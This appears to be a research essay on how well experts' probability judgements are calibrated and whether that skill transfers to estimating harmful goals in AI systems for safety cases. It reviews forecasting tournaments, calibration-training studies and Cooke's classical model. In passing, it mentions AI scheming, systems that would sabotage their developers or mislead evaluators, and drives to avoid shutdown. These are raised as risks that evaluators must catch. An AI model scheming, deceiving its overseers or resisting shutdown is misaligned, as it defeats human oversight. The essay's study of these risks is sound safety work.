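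Style of thinking did separate good forecasters from bad ones. Tetlock called some experts hedgehogs, because they applied one big idea to everything, and others foxes, because they pieced together many smaller ideas and distrusted grand ones. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. According to a summary of the book by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, their advantage held for short-term and long-term forecasts, and for both specialists and dilettantes. This is the book's best evidence that part of calibration is a general skill, but it compares forecasters only with each other. A fox could be better calibrated than a hedgehog on every subject and still, on a new subject, give a 5% probability to events that happen 20% of the time.

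Collins reports two further results that matter for safety cases. When Tetlock broke down experts' forecasts, he found that they had almost always worked out the odds as if their own view of the world were correct. The previous section described an expert who is 90% sure of a theory on which 1% of AI systems have harmful goals, and who should say 5% once she allows for being wrong about the theory. If she reasons as Tetlock's experts did, she will say 1%. Tetlock's experts also changed their minds too little when events contradicted their theories. Foxes moved by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by about 19%.

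The other result comes from an exercise in which Tetlock had experts split a question into scenarios. When he asked only whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he asked about combinations of election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' added up to 209%. Scaling the probabilities back to 100% still left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Safety cases also require experts to judge a claim in parts, such as Balesni and colleagues' three factors for scheming. So even an expert with a good record on whole questions might be poorly calibrated on the parts.

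The economist Bryan Caplan objects in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that experts would find too easy. The results therefore show that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not how well they judge the core findings of their fields. I expect a chemist to be right about most of chemistry, for example. Caplan's objection offers little reassurance about experts on AI goals, however, because they have few settled findings about when training produces harmful goals.

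Tetlock's experts had some excuses. Moore and colleagues point out that they had no incentive for accuracy, no training in using probabilities, little practice and, perhaps most importantly, no feedback that was prompt and unambiguous. A later project provided the incentives, training, practice and feedback they had lacked.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a series of much larger forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, competed against four other research groups, and after two years its forecasts were so much more accurate that IARPA stopped funding the others. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years.

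The questions were about world politics, for example who would win Taiwan's presidential election or whether North Korea would test another nuclear device. IARPA wrote them so that nobody could dispute the answers. Most closed within a year, and the average question was open for 114 days. Forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. The project calculated Brier scores once ten questions had closed, updated them each time another closed, and ranked the forecasters on a leaderboard.

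In an experiment within this setting, the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive either an hour of training or none. The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, warned them about overconfidence, and included a practice test with feedback. In the table below, confidence is the probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they thought most likely, and the hit rate is how often that outcome occurred. Small mismatches in the table are due to rounding.

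| Working arrangement | Confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

These are very good results. By comparison, laboratory studies of confidence have found average overconfidence of about 9 points, and the experts in Tetlock's earlier work averaged 12. The forecasters were not specialists. They rated their own expertise on each question, and these ratings were only weakly related to their accuracy or calibration.

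Forecasters were less reliable at the top of the scale than the averages suggest, and a safety case would rely most on forecasts in that range. People said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but only 84% of those forecasts were right. Outcomes they rated 95% likely happened 90% of the time. The worst errors came from people who made extreme forecasts soon after a question opened. An expert who vouches for a new AI system before its release is also making an extreme forecast early, but the question may never be resolved.

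IARPA also avoided questions whose answers seemed more than 90% or less than 10% likely, because it considered them too easy. The project therefore provides excellent evidence about the calibration of forecasts such as 65%, but rather little about forecasts such as 1%. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated in the middle of the scale and still be wrong by a factor of ten about rare events, and this record would hardly show it.

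Moore and colleagues left superforecasters out of these figures. Each year the project gave this name to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters and put them together in elite teams. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that they became more accurate on the next year's questions. If luck had produced their scores, they should have fallen back towards the average. Another research group found that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts on the same questions by roughly 30%.

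The superforecasters' advantage lasted for years and held across a wide range of political and economic questions. Some of it may have come from working in elite teams, since teamwork made ordinary forecasters more accurate too. Mellers and colleagues describe the superforecasters as "super-generalists", because the tournament covered too many topics for anyone to master.

Mellers and colleagues also tested whether the superforecasters' skill extended to other tasks. They gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates sentences such as "It is likely that China will seize control of Second Thomas Shoal" and asked what probability each expressed. A consistent judge should read "likely" in much the same way whatever the event. Other tasks tested whether people chose the most informative evidence and revised probabilities correctly. Superforecasters did at least as well as the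 other groups by every standard. This adds to the evidence that their skill is general, but the tasks measured orderly reasoning, and someone can reason in an orderly way from a false idea of how AI systems work.

### Weather forecasters, physicians and the role of feedback

Researchers usually cite weather forecasters as the best-calibrated profession, largely because of the work of Murphy and Winkler. Moore and colleagues report that meteorologists in Murphy and Winkler's 1977 study had an average Brier score of 0.13 for forecasts of next-day rain or snow. The Good Judgment forecasters scored 0.14 in the last week before a question closed and 0.10 on the last day. But a Brier score alone doesn't prove calibration or skill. Where it rains on 15% of days, someone who says 15% every day will also score about 0.13. Calibration curves, which compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies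 at each level of confidence, are stronger evidence, and the Good Judgment forecasters also resembled the meteorologists on these.

Physicians are the standard contrast to well-calibrated forecasters. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) asked physicians at a clinic to estimate the probability of pneumonia in patients with a cough, and compared the estimates with chest X-rays. The physicians gave probabilities that were far too high, even though they had medical training, had examined the patients themselves and were answering a question from their daily work.

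Doctors can give quite different probabilities when they see the same case twice. In a study by Skånér and colleagues that Mellers and colleagues describe, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which the researchers presented twice. A doctor's two estimates for the same case differed by more than 10 percentage points in 38% of the comparisons, and by more than 20 points in 13%. Nobody could find out what had happened to the patients, so the researchers couldn't measure calibration, but many of the estimates were too unstable to support fine distinctions. Developers could run the same check on experts who judge AI goals, by showing them the same evidence about a model twice, some months apart. If an expert's estimate rose from 1% to 15%, developers would have little reason to rely on the 1%.

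The usual explanation for the contrast is feedback. Shanteau (1992) and Kahneman and Klein (2009) argued that expert judgement becomes reliable only when there are cues that predict the outcome and the expert gets regular, clear feedback and many chances to learn from it. A weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained. Mellers and colleagues list professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as others who get such feedback and are well calibrated in their domains. Physicians get less complete feedback. They usually order an X-ray only if they already suspect pneumonia, and they may never hear from the patients they send home.

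The Good Judgment Project doesn't fit this explanation neatly. If people become calibrated by learning from feedback, they should improve with experience, yet Moore and colleagues found that forecasters were well calibrated from the start, with no significant difference between those in their first, second and third years. Perhaps people are careful when they know their forecasts will be scored, whether or not they learn from the scores. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their data reveal little about the cause.

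A rival explanation is that the professions face different questions. A problem that Mellers and colleagues used in their tests shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1% of women who attend routine screening have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having cancer, because so many more women are healthy. If half the women had cancer, the same result would mean an 89% chance. A doctor who thinks only about the test and answers 80% in both settings is far too confident in the first and slightly underconfident in the second, although neither her skill nor her feedback has changed.

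Pneumonia is uncommon among people with a cough, so a doctor who neglects this base rate will overestimate the probability of pneumonia. Mellers and colleagues cite the pneumonia study as an example of this error. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. But question difficulty can't explain why the Good Judgment forecasters did so well, because IARPA chose hard questions on purpose.

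Weather forecasters and physicians differ in both feedback and base rates, so we can't tell from their records how much each contributes to the difference in calibration. If feedback matters most, experts could become calibrated about AI goals by practising on many models with known planted goals. If base rates matter most, this practice could mislead them. Researchers might plant a harmful goal in half of the practice models, and an expert who learned to expect that rate would then greatly overestimate the risk in a population where harmful goals were rare. Nobody knows the real rate, so she couldn't correct for the difference.

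### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the nearest thing to a scored record of forecasts on AI. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions.

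The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

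Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Track records on AI goals could have the same flaw. If audits rarely find a harmful goal, someone who always answers "no harmful goal" will score very well without examining any of the models.

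AI progress surprised both groups. The table shows the average probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. The benchmarks are MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
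|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid improvement in large language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would occur. Because they were linked, that chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four figures. The result is therefore closer to one bad surprise than to four, and one surprise can't establish that a group is miscalibrated. It does show that people with outstanding records on political questions can still be badly wrong about AI.

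The specialists may have forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters because they were more optimistic about the technologies they worked on, and not because they knew the subject better. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but their climate forecasts were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

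The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the comparison gave no reason to trust high estimates of the risk from AI over low ones, or the reverse.

Given this result, a decision-maker can't settle the dispute over long-term risk by asking which side has the better short-term record. But the result does not show that forecasting skill fails to carry over to long-term questions. The institute correlated short-term accuracy with what people believe about 2100, because nobody can yet know how accurate those beliefs are. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 10%. Skilled forecasters all say something close to 10%, while half of the unskilled ones say 2% and the other half say 18%. Skill has carried over, yet its correlation with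 the size of the estimate is zero. Detecting this pattern would require checking whether the estimates of forecasters with good short-term records lie closer together than those of other forecasters, and even close agreement could come from a shared mistake.

The test might also have missed a real correlation, since 38 questions with overlapping causes measure a person's skill only roughly. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would shrink to about 0.15 in the data, roughly the smallest that is statistically significant with 169 people. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030 and should allow a better test of medium-term skill.

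### More recent forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. So far, its forecasts can be checked on only a handful of separate questions. One, asked in late 2025, was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. A reader commented beneath the post that this meant five problems out of 15, and that four earlier models had together already solved three. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, though the forecast was still too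 low.

A second case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Participants forecast a measure used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

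A calibrated forecaster's median should be too low half the time, so a single low median isn't evidence of poor calibration. A run of low medians is more worrying, and they now look consistently too low, though this may not always have been the case. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasts were biased towards faster progress. If the bias can change direction within a few years, using old forecasts to correct new ones might make the new ones worse.

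All the AI questions with known answers in these tournaments concern capabilities. Someone who foresaw the Olympiad gold medal has shown some understanding of how quickly AI systems improve, but we learn little from this about whether she can recognise a system that would sabotage its developer. Forecasts of how particular models behave in tests are more relevant to that ability, but researchers have only recently begun to score them.

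### Who counts as an expert on AI goals

Tetlock could identify political experts by their degrees and jobs. It is less clear whom to ask about AI goals, and the choice can affect the answer a good deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

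*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academic researchers, about how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only its name. The alignment problem was better known, but 33% had still never heard of it or knew only its name.

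The respondents also disagreed about whether future AI systems will have goals at all. Thirty-seven percent agreed that these systems will be tools without goals or drives of their own. About half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems. An expert in the first group might put the chance of a harmful goal near zero before seeing any evidence about a particular model.

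Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence did go with less agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Worried people may also be more likely to read about AI safety in the first place. When Field had respondents read short passages about AI risk, their opinions barely changed. (A short passage is a weak substitute for knowing the research, so this doesn't refute his suggestion.)

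An expert who has never considered instrumental convergence may overlook one way a system could come to resist its developers, but knowing the idea doesn't make her calibrated. Tetlock's specialists knew far more about their subjects than outsiders did but forecast them no better. An AI safety researcher who explains everything through one theory may have the same weakness as Tetlock's hedgehogs.

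The survey's sample also limits what we can conclude about the profession. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Still, the groups differed widely. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 for the claim that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 2.9 for academics and 2.7 for people in industry. If a developer chose its panel from only one of these groups, the probability in its safety case could depend heavily on which group it chose, and no group has a record on AI goals that would justify preferring it.

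## Experiments on whether calibration training carries over

Weather forecasters and physicians differ in too many ways for their records to show what makes people calibrated. To isolate the effect of training, researchers can give some people feedback on one kind of question, leave others untrained, and then test everybody on another kind. If the trained group is better calibrated on the new questions, something it learned probably carried over.

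Many of these experiments ask for ranges instead of probabilities. For example, a participant might give a low and a high figure for the height of the Hoover Dam, chosen so that she is 80% sure the true height lies between them. If she is well calibrated, about 80% of her ranges will contain the true value. Her hit rate is the share of her ranges that do. A hit rate below 80% means her ranges are too narrow, which is a form of overconfidence. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time.

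### The first training experiments

Adams and Adams (1961) reported that people who trained on a series of tasks also became better calibrated on a separate task, though they improved less on it than on the tasks they had practised. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) describe this result and several later ones in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*.

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants a much longer course. In each of 11 sessions, participants stated 200 probabilities and then received comprehensive feedback. They learned a good deal from the first round of feedback and very little from the next 2,000 judgements. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Babadimas and colleagues describe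 those two tasks as dissimilar to the trained one and say that participants apparently didn't connect them with what they had learned.

In 1999 Bornstein and Zickafoose compared general knowledge with eyewitness memory. People's confidence and accuracy were stable across the two, and training on general-knowledge questions reduced their overconfidence about what they had witnessed. But neither their calibration nor their discrimination improved. Both results are possible because overconfidence here is average confidence minus average accuracy. Suppose a witness is 90% sure of half her answers and 50% sure of the rest, and 70% of each half are correct. Her average confidence is 70%, the same as her accuracy, so she isn't overconfident overall. She is still poorly calibrated, because her confidence is off by 20 points in each half, and it doesn't help a court decide which answers to believe.

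### Training petroleum students on general knowledge

Babadimas and colleagues tested directly whether calibration training transfers. Oil companies employ engineers and geoscientists in many specialties, and one general course would be cheaper than a separate course for each. The 54 participants, all students or recent graduates of the Australian School of Petroleum in Adelaide, first gave 80% ranges for 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses.

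The researchers then divided the participants into two groups with similar scores and emailed one group a training document. It showed each person how overconfident they had been, plotted their ranges against the true answers, and included advice to give wider ranges. The control group received no feedback. Both groups then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.

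On general knowledge, the trained group's hit rate rose from 42% to about 59%, significantly above the control group's. On the petroleum questions, the trained group's hit rate was only about 50%, very slightly below the control group's. The control group's hit rate was around 50% on all three tests.

Whether the training carried over depends on the comparison. The trained group scored 8 points higher on petroleum than on its own first test, a statistically significant gain about half as large as its gain on general knowledge. But it did no better on petroleum than the control group. The two results differ because the trained group started slightly behind. If it really was worse calibrated at the start, catching up was an improvement. But the initial gap was small enough to be due to chance, and a group that scores low by bad luck tends to score higher the next time even without training.

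A fairer test would compare how much each group changed between the first test and the petroleum test. Babadimas and colleagues report that the groups' scores changed differently over the three tests, but this result also includes the undisputed gain on general knowledge. Their only strong conclusion is that any transfer was well short of complete.

The study was also small, with 25 people in the trained group and 29 in the control group. A gap of roughly ten points between the groups on general knowledge was only just significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect half that size on petroleum.

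After the initial division, the researchers also moved two people from the trained group to the control group. Both had done badly on a short quiz about the training document, and the researchers assumed they hadn't read it. These two may well have been less careful than the others, in which case moving them made the training look more effective than it was. Even so, the trained group had no advantage on petroleum.

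Another imbalance is that 72% of the control group had already taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. People who had taken the course were about as overconfident as those who hadn't, so this imbalance probably didn't hide any transfer. Babadimas and colleagues suspect that those who took the course had not practised regularly since. A developer should therefore not put much weight on an expert having once taken a calibration course.

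Babadimas and colleagues think the participants may have failed to recognise that the advice also applied to petroleum, perhaps because people think differently about their own field. If so, a reminder might be enough, but the experiment didn't include one. A reminder also wouldn't solve a larger problem. Even on general knowledge, the training closed slightly less than half of the gap between 42% and 80%, and on petroleum it closed about a fifth at most.

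### Wider ranges and better estimates

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment* (Goldenson and Stoddard, 2013) reports a similar comparison by the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants gave 90% ranges for three sets of ten questions about software projects, such as how many lines of code a program contained. Only seven of the 14 people in the first group had attended a general session the day before, with four sets of trivia questions and a discussion of the answers after each set.

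Those who had attended the general session had higher hit rates on all three sets of software questions, although the difference was significant only for the second set. They also gave wider ranges, especially on the first two sets. Their best estimates, which the researchers took from the middle of each range, were no more accurate than other people's, so the general session seems to have taught them only to allow for larger errors. This lesson took some time to apply. One participant wrote, "Went back to my bad habits for the first test", and reported widening the ranges after that.

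Goldenson and Stoddard don't say that they assigned people to the general session at random, and people who volunteer for an extra session may already be more careful. With seven people in each group, one or two unusual participants could also have produced much of the difference.

Participants' best estimates improved when they received relevant information. For the second and third sets of questions, Goldenson and Stoddard added details about each project and a table of comparable projects. Among all 29 people who answered the software questions, the median error fell from 88% of the true value on the first set to 19% on the third. The drop probably exaggerates the improvement, because some later questions asked what year a project began, and an answer that is ten years off counts as an error of only half a percent. Participants' ranges also narrowed between the second and third sets. For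 an expert on AI goals, the equivalent of that table would be a set of comparable models whose goals somebody had already established.

More recent experiments have had conflicting results on whether short, general training works at all. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores. The training was generic, so this is some evidence of transfer. However, the analysis relied on comparing similar students, who may still have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

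Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested a form of feedback meant to train large numbers of people on any subject. They ran two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, many times more than in the Adelaide study, and found that the feedback did not improve calibration. They note that the methods known to work usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators, so their result is evidence mainly against cheap, automated feedback.

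Another question is how long any benefit lasts. *Developing expert political judgment* criticises earlier training research for using poorly motivated students and one-off tasks, which can't distinguish a lasting skill from a brief prompt to think harder. The Good Judgment Project's training avoided these faults, but the forecasters used it on the political questions it had prepared them for.

### What expertise adds

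People who know a subject well may need less training because they already know the limits of their knowledge. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Everyone gave 90% ranges for 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. This let the researchers separate the effect of expertise from other differences between the groups.

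On questions that asked for a percentage, experts gave narrower ranges than novices, and the middle of their ranges was closer to the truth. These differences almost cancelled out in the hit rate, because better-centred ranges contain the true value more often but narrower ones contain it less often. Experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and novices' 41%, which was not a significant difference. On questions about quantities, experts did a little better, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because the IT quantities were so large (over 27 billion on average) that students found it hard to make their ranges wide enough.

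The experts had learned more about their subject but used the knowledge to be more precise, so they remained about as overconfident as before. An outsider might misread this precision. When McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 other students to predict the results for the percentage questions, the students expected experts to have a hit rate of about 75% and novices 48%. If an AI specialist says that between 1% and 3% of some class of models have harmful goals, and a less specialised researcher says between 0.5% and 20%, a reader of the safety case would probably trust the specialist's range more, although it may be no more likely to contain the true figure.

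Experts have done better at tasks from their daily work. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1982 study by Tomassini and colleagues in which professional auditors estimated account balances, and their 98% ranges contained the true balance 93% of the time. The auditors had received detailed training and a chance to revise their answers, so it isn't clear how much their experience contributed. Their ranges still missed the true balance 7% of the time, three and a half times the 2% they had allowed for.

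Expertise can also make people confident about a whole subject without helping them judge particular cases. Glenberg and Epstein (1987), in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, recruited students who had taken university courses in physics or music theory. The students read 32 short texts, half on each subject, rated their confidence that they could judge an inference from each text, and then took a true-or-false test. Glenberg and Epstein call the result calibration, but they measured discrimination, which is whether a student was more confident about a text she got right than about one she got wrong.

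Within a single subject, students' confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing the texts they got right from those they got wrong. They had been more confident about the text they got right 53% of the time in music and 51% in physics, excluding ties in confidence. Students who had taken more physics courses were worse at making this distinction between physics texts. The researchers' statistical model predicts about 66% for a student with no physics courses and an average number of music courses, but only 51% for a student with an average number of both.

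When Glenberg and Epstein pooled the two subjects, students did better, at about 60%, apparently because they knew which subject they were stronger in. A formula based only on how many courses each student had taken in each subject predicted the test results just as well as the students' own ratings, even though it included no information about how well they had understood a given text.

An expert on AI goals could make the same mistake. She may understand the subject better than most people, and knowing this could make her confident about every model she examines without helping her tell which one has a hidden goal.

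Students judged whether their answers were right much more accurately after attempting the question. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, they were more confident in the right one about 70% of the time. The attempt gave them evidence about the specific question, such as whether they could recall anything relevant.

Glenberg and Epstein also looked for students who were consistently good at judging their own understanding, and found none. The correlation between a student's discrimination on the first day and on the second was −0.03, while the correlation for confidence was 0.84. Each day's score came from only 16 texts, so chance may have hidden a real ability. Still, the experiment suggests that students' confidence is more stable than their ability to judge what they have understood.

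### General habits and knowledge of difficulty

People can carry a habit, such as widening their ranges or avoiding 0% and 100%, from one subject to another. But to know how much to widen their ranges, they need to know how large their errors are on the new questions. *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) warns that feedback may only tempt people to lower their probabilities mechanically. This works if the practice questions and the new ones are equally hard, but otherwise it may leave people no better prepared than before, or worse. A mechanical adjustment would also explain why Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees learned nearly everything from their first feedback, since one round is enough for people to learn that their probabilities are too high.

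To see how a fixed habit can fail, take a person whose 80% ranges contain the true value 42% of the time, as the trained group's did at first in Adelaide. If her errors follow a bell curve, she needs to make her ranges about 2.3 times as wide. Suppose she learns to do exactly this and then applies it to two new subjects, one harder for her and one easier:

| Questions | Hit rate with her old ranges | Hit rate with ranges 2.3 times as wide |
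|---|---|---|
| Practice questions | 42% | 80% |
| Harder subject | 20% | 44% |
| Easier subject | 80% | 99.7% |

The habit helps her on the harder subject, but she remains badly overconfident. It makes her ranges far too wide on the easier subject, where she was already calibrated.

The same thing can happen with small probabilities. Suppose an expert learns from practice questions to double any small probability, and so raises her estimate that a model has a harmful goal from 2% to 4%. Her new estimate is closer to the true rate if 20% of such models have harmful goals, but further from it if only 1% do.

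Fischhoff and colleagues found a further limitation of avoiding extreme numbers in an experiment with 175 people. The participants answered 50 two-choice general-knowledge questions, sorted them into piles by how sure they were, and then gave each pile a probability. The researchers hoped that sorting would make people think harder about what they knew, but it made almost no difference to their calibration.

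Sorting did reduce claims of certainty among people who could use only three piles. They made such claims about half as often as an earlier group that had answered the same questions without sorting. But about 20% of the answers they called certain were still wrong, the same share as in the earlier group. If training has a similar effect on AI experts, they might give developers extreme estimates such as "1%" less often, without those estimates becoming any more reliable.

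Sarah Lichtenstein helped run the training experiments of 1980, but two years later she and Kadane suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They thought that calibration experiments could still help psychologists understand confidence.

The experiments on transfer also don't test whether training carries over to questions that nobody can score. No experiment of this design could, however large its sample, because researchers need the answers to the second set of questions to measure transfer. In Adelaide, the participants received no feedback on petroleum before answering, which put them in much the same position as an expert on AI goals, but the researchers could look up how stiff sandstone is.

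In experiments, calibration has carried over only partially at best, even between two sets of questions in the same format. There would be more reason to expect some of it to carry over from questions that researchers can score to questions about AI goals if it carried over reliably between many different subjects. An expert on AI goals may also face a system that is trying to mislead her, a problem that doesn't arise with factual questions such as how many countries the Nile crosses.

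## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Instead of training experts to be better calibrated, an analyst can find out which of them already give reliable probabilities and listen mainly to those people. The best-known way to do this is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology. He and two colleagues proposed its scores in 1988, and analysts have since applied it to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. In each of these cases, as with AI goals, someone had to make a decision before anyone knew the answers.

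The analyst asks the experts two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones she needs answered. Seed questions come from the same field, and she knows their answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. She then weights each expert's answers to the target questions by his performance on the seed questions. If this worked for AI goals, a developer could test its experts in an afternoon instead of waiting for a track record.

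### How the classical model works

For each question, an expert gives three figures, his 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. He should think the true answer has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest figure, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. The three figures divide the possible answers into four bins. If he is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle bins and 5% in the highest.

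The calibration score measures how well the observed shares fit the expected ones. TU Delft's *2.3.4 Computing calibration scores*, part of an online course, gives the formula:

I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

calibration score = 1 − F(2mI(s,p))

Here p is the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), s is the observed shares, and m is the number of seed questions. I(s,p) is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they differ more. Empty bins add nothing to it. F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which converts the mismatch into a probability. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance.

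The table applies the formula to five experts who each answered ten seed questions. The third row is TU Delft's own example.

| True answers in the four bins | Inside the expert's 90% ranges | I(s,p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.044 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.105 | 0.55 |
| 1, 2, 5, 2 | 7 of 10 | 0.237 | 0.19 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.751 | 0.002 |
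| 0, 0, 10, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.799 | 0.001 |

The first expert's 2mI is 0.89, and a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly 83% of the time. That 83% is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true answer in each outer bin. The fourth expert's 2mI is 15.0. Six of the ten true answers fell outside his ranges, which would almost never happen to a calibrated person. The last expert's ranges contained all ten answers, but each answer was above his middle figure, so he consistently guessed too low.

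Cooke now prefers to call this score "statistical accuracy", because engineers take "calibration" to mean adjusting the experts like instruments. Unlike the miscalibration term in the Brier score, it measures how strong the evidence is that an expert is miscalibrated, not how large the expert's errors are. A badly calibrated expert can therefore score well when there are few questions.

Anyone can avoid missing the truth by giving very wide ranges. The model therefore includes an information score, which rises as an expert's ranges get narrower compared with the span of all the experts' answers. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the length of the 90% range. The analyst weights experts in proportion to the product of their calibration and information scores, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst usually chooses the cutoff that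 gives the panel's combined answer the highest product of the two scores on the seed questions.

A fictional panel from TU Delft shows how the scores interact (the products are rounded):

| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 |
| B | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.339 | 0.434 |
| C | 0.327 | 1.354 | 0.443 | 0.566 |

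Expert A is the most precise of the three but gets almost no weight. Expert C gets more weight than B despite a lower calibration score, because C's ranges are much narrower. This pattern is typical because calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands. Experts with comparatively very low calibration scores therefore have almost no influence, and differences in information scores can determine which of the remaining experts gets the most weight.

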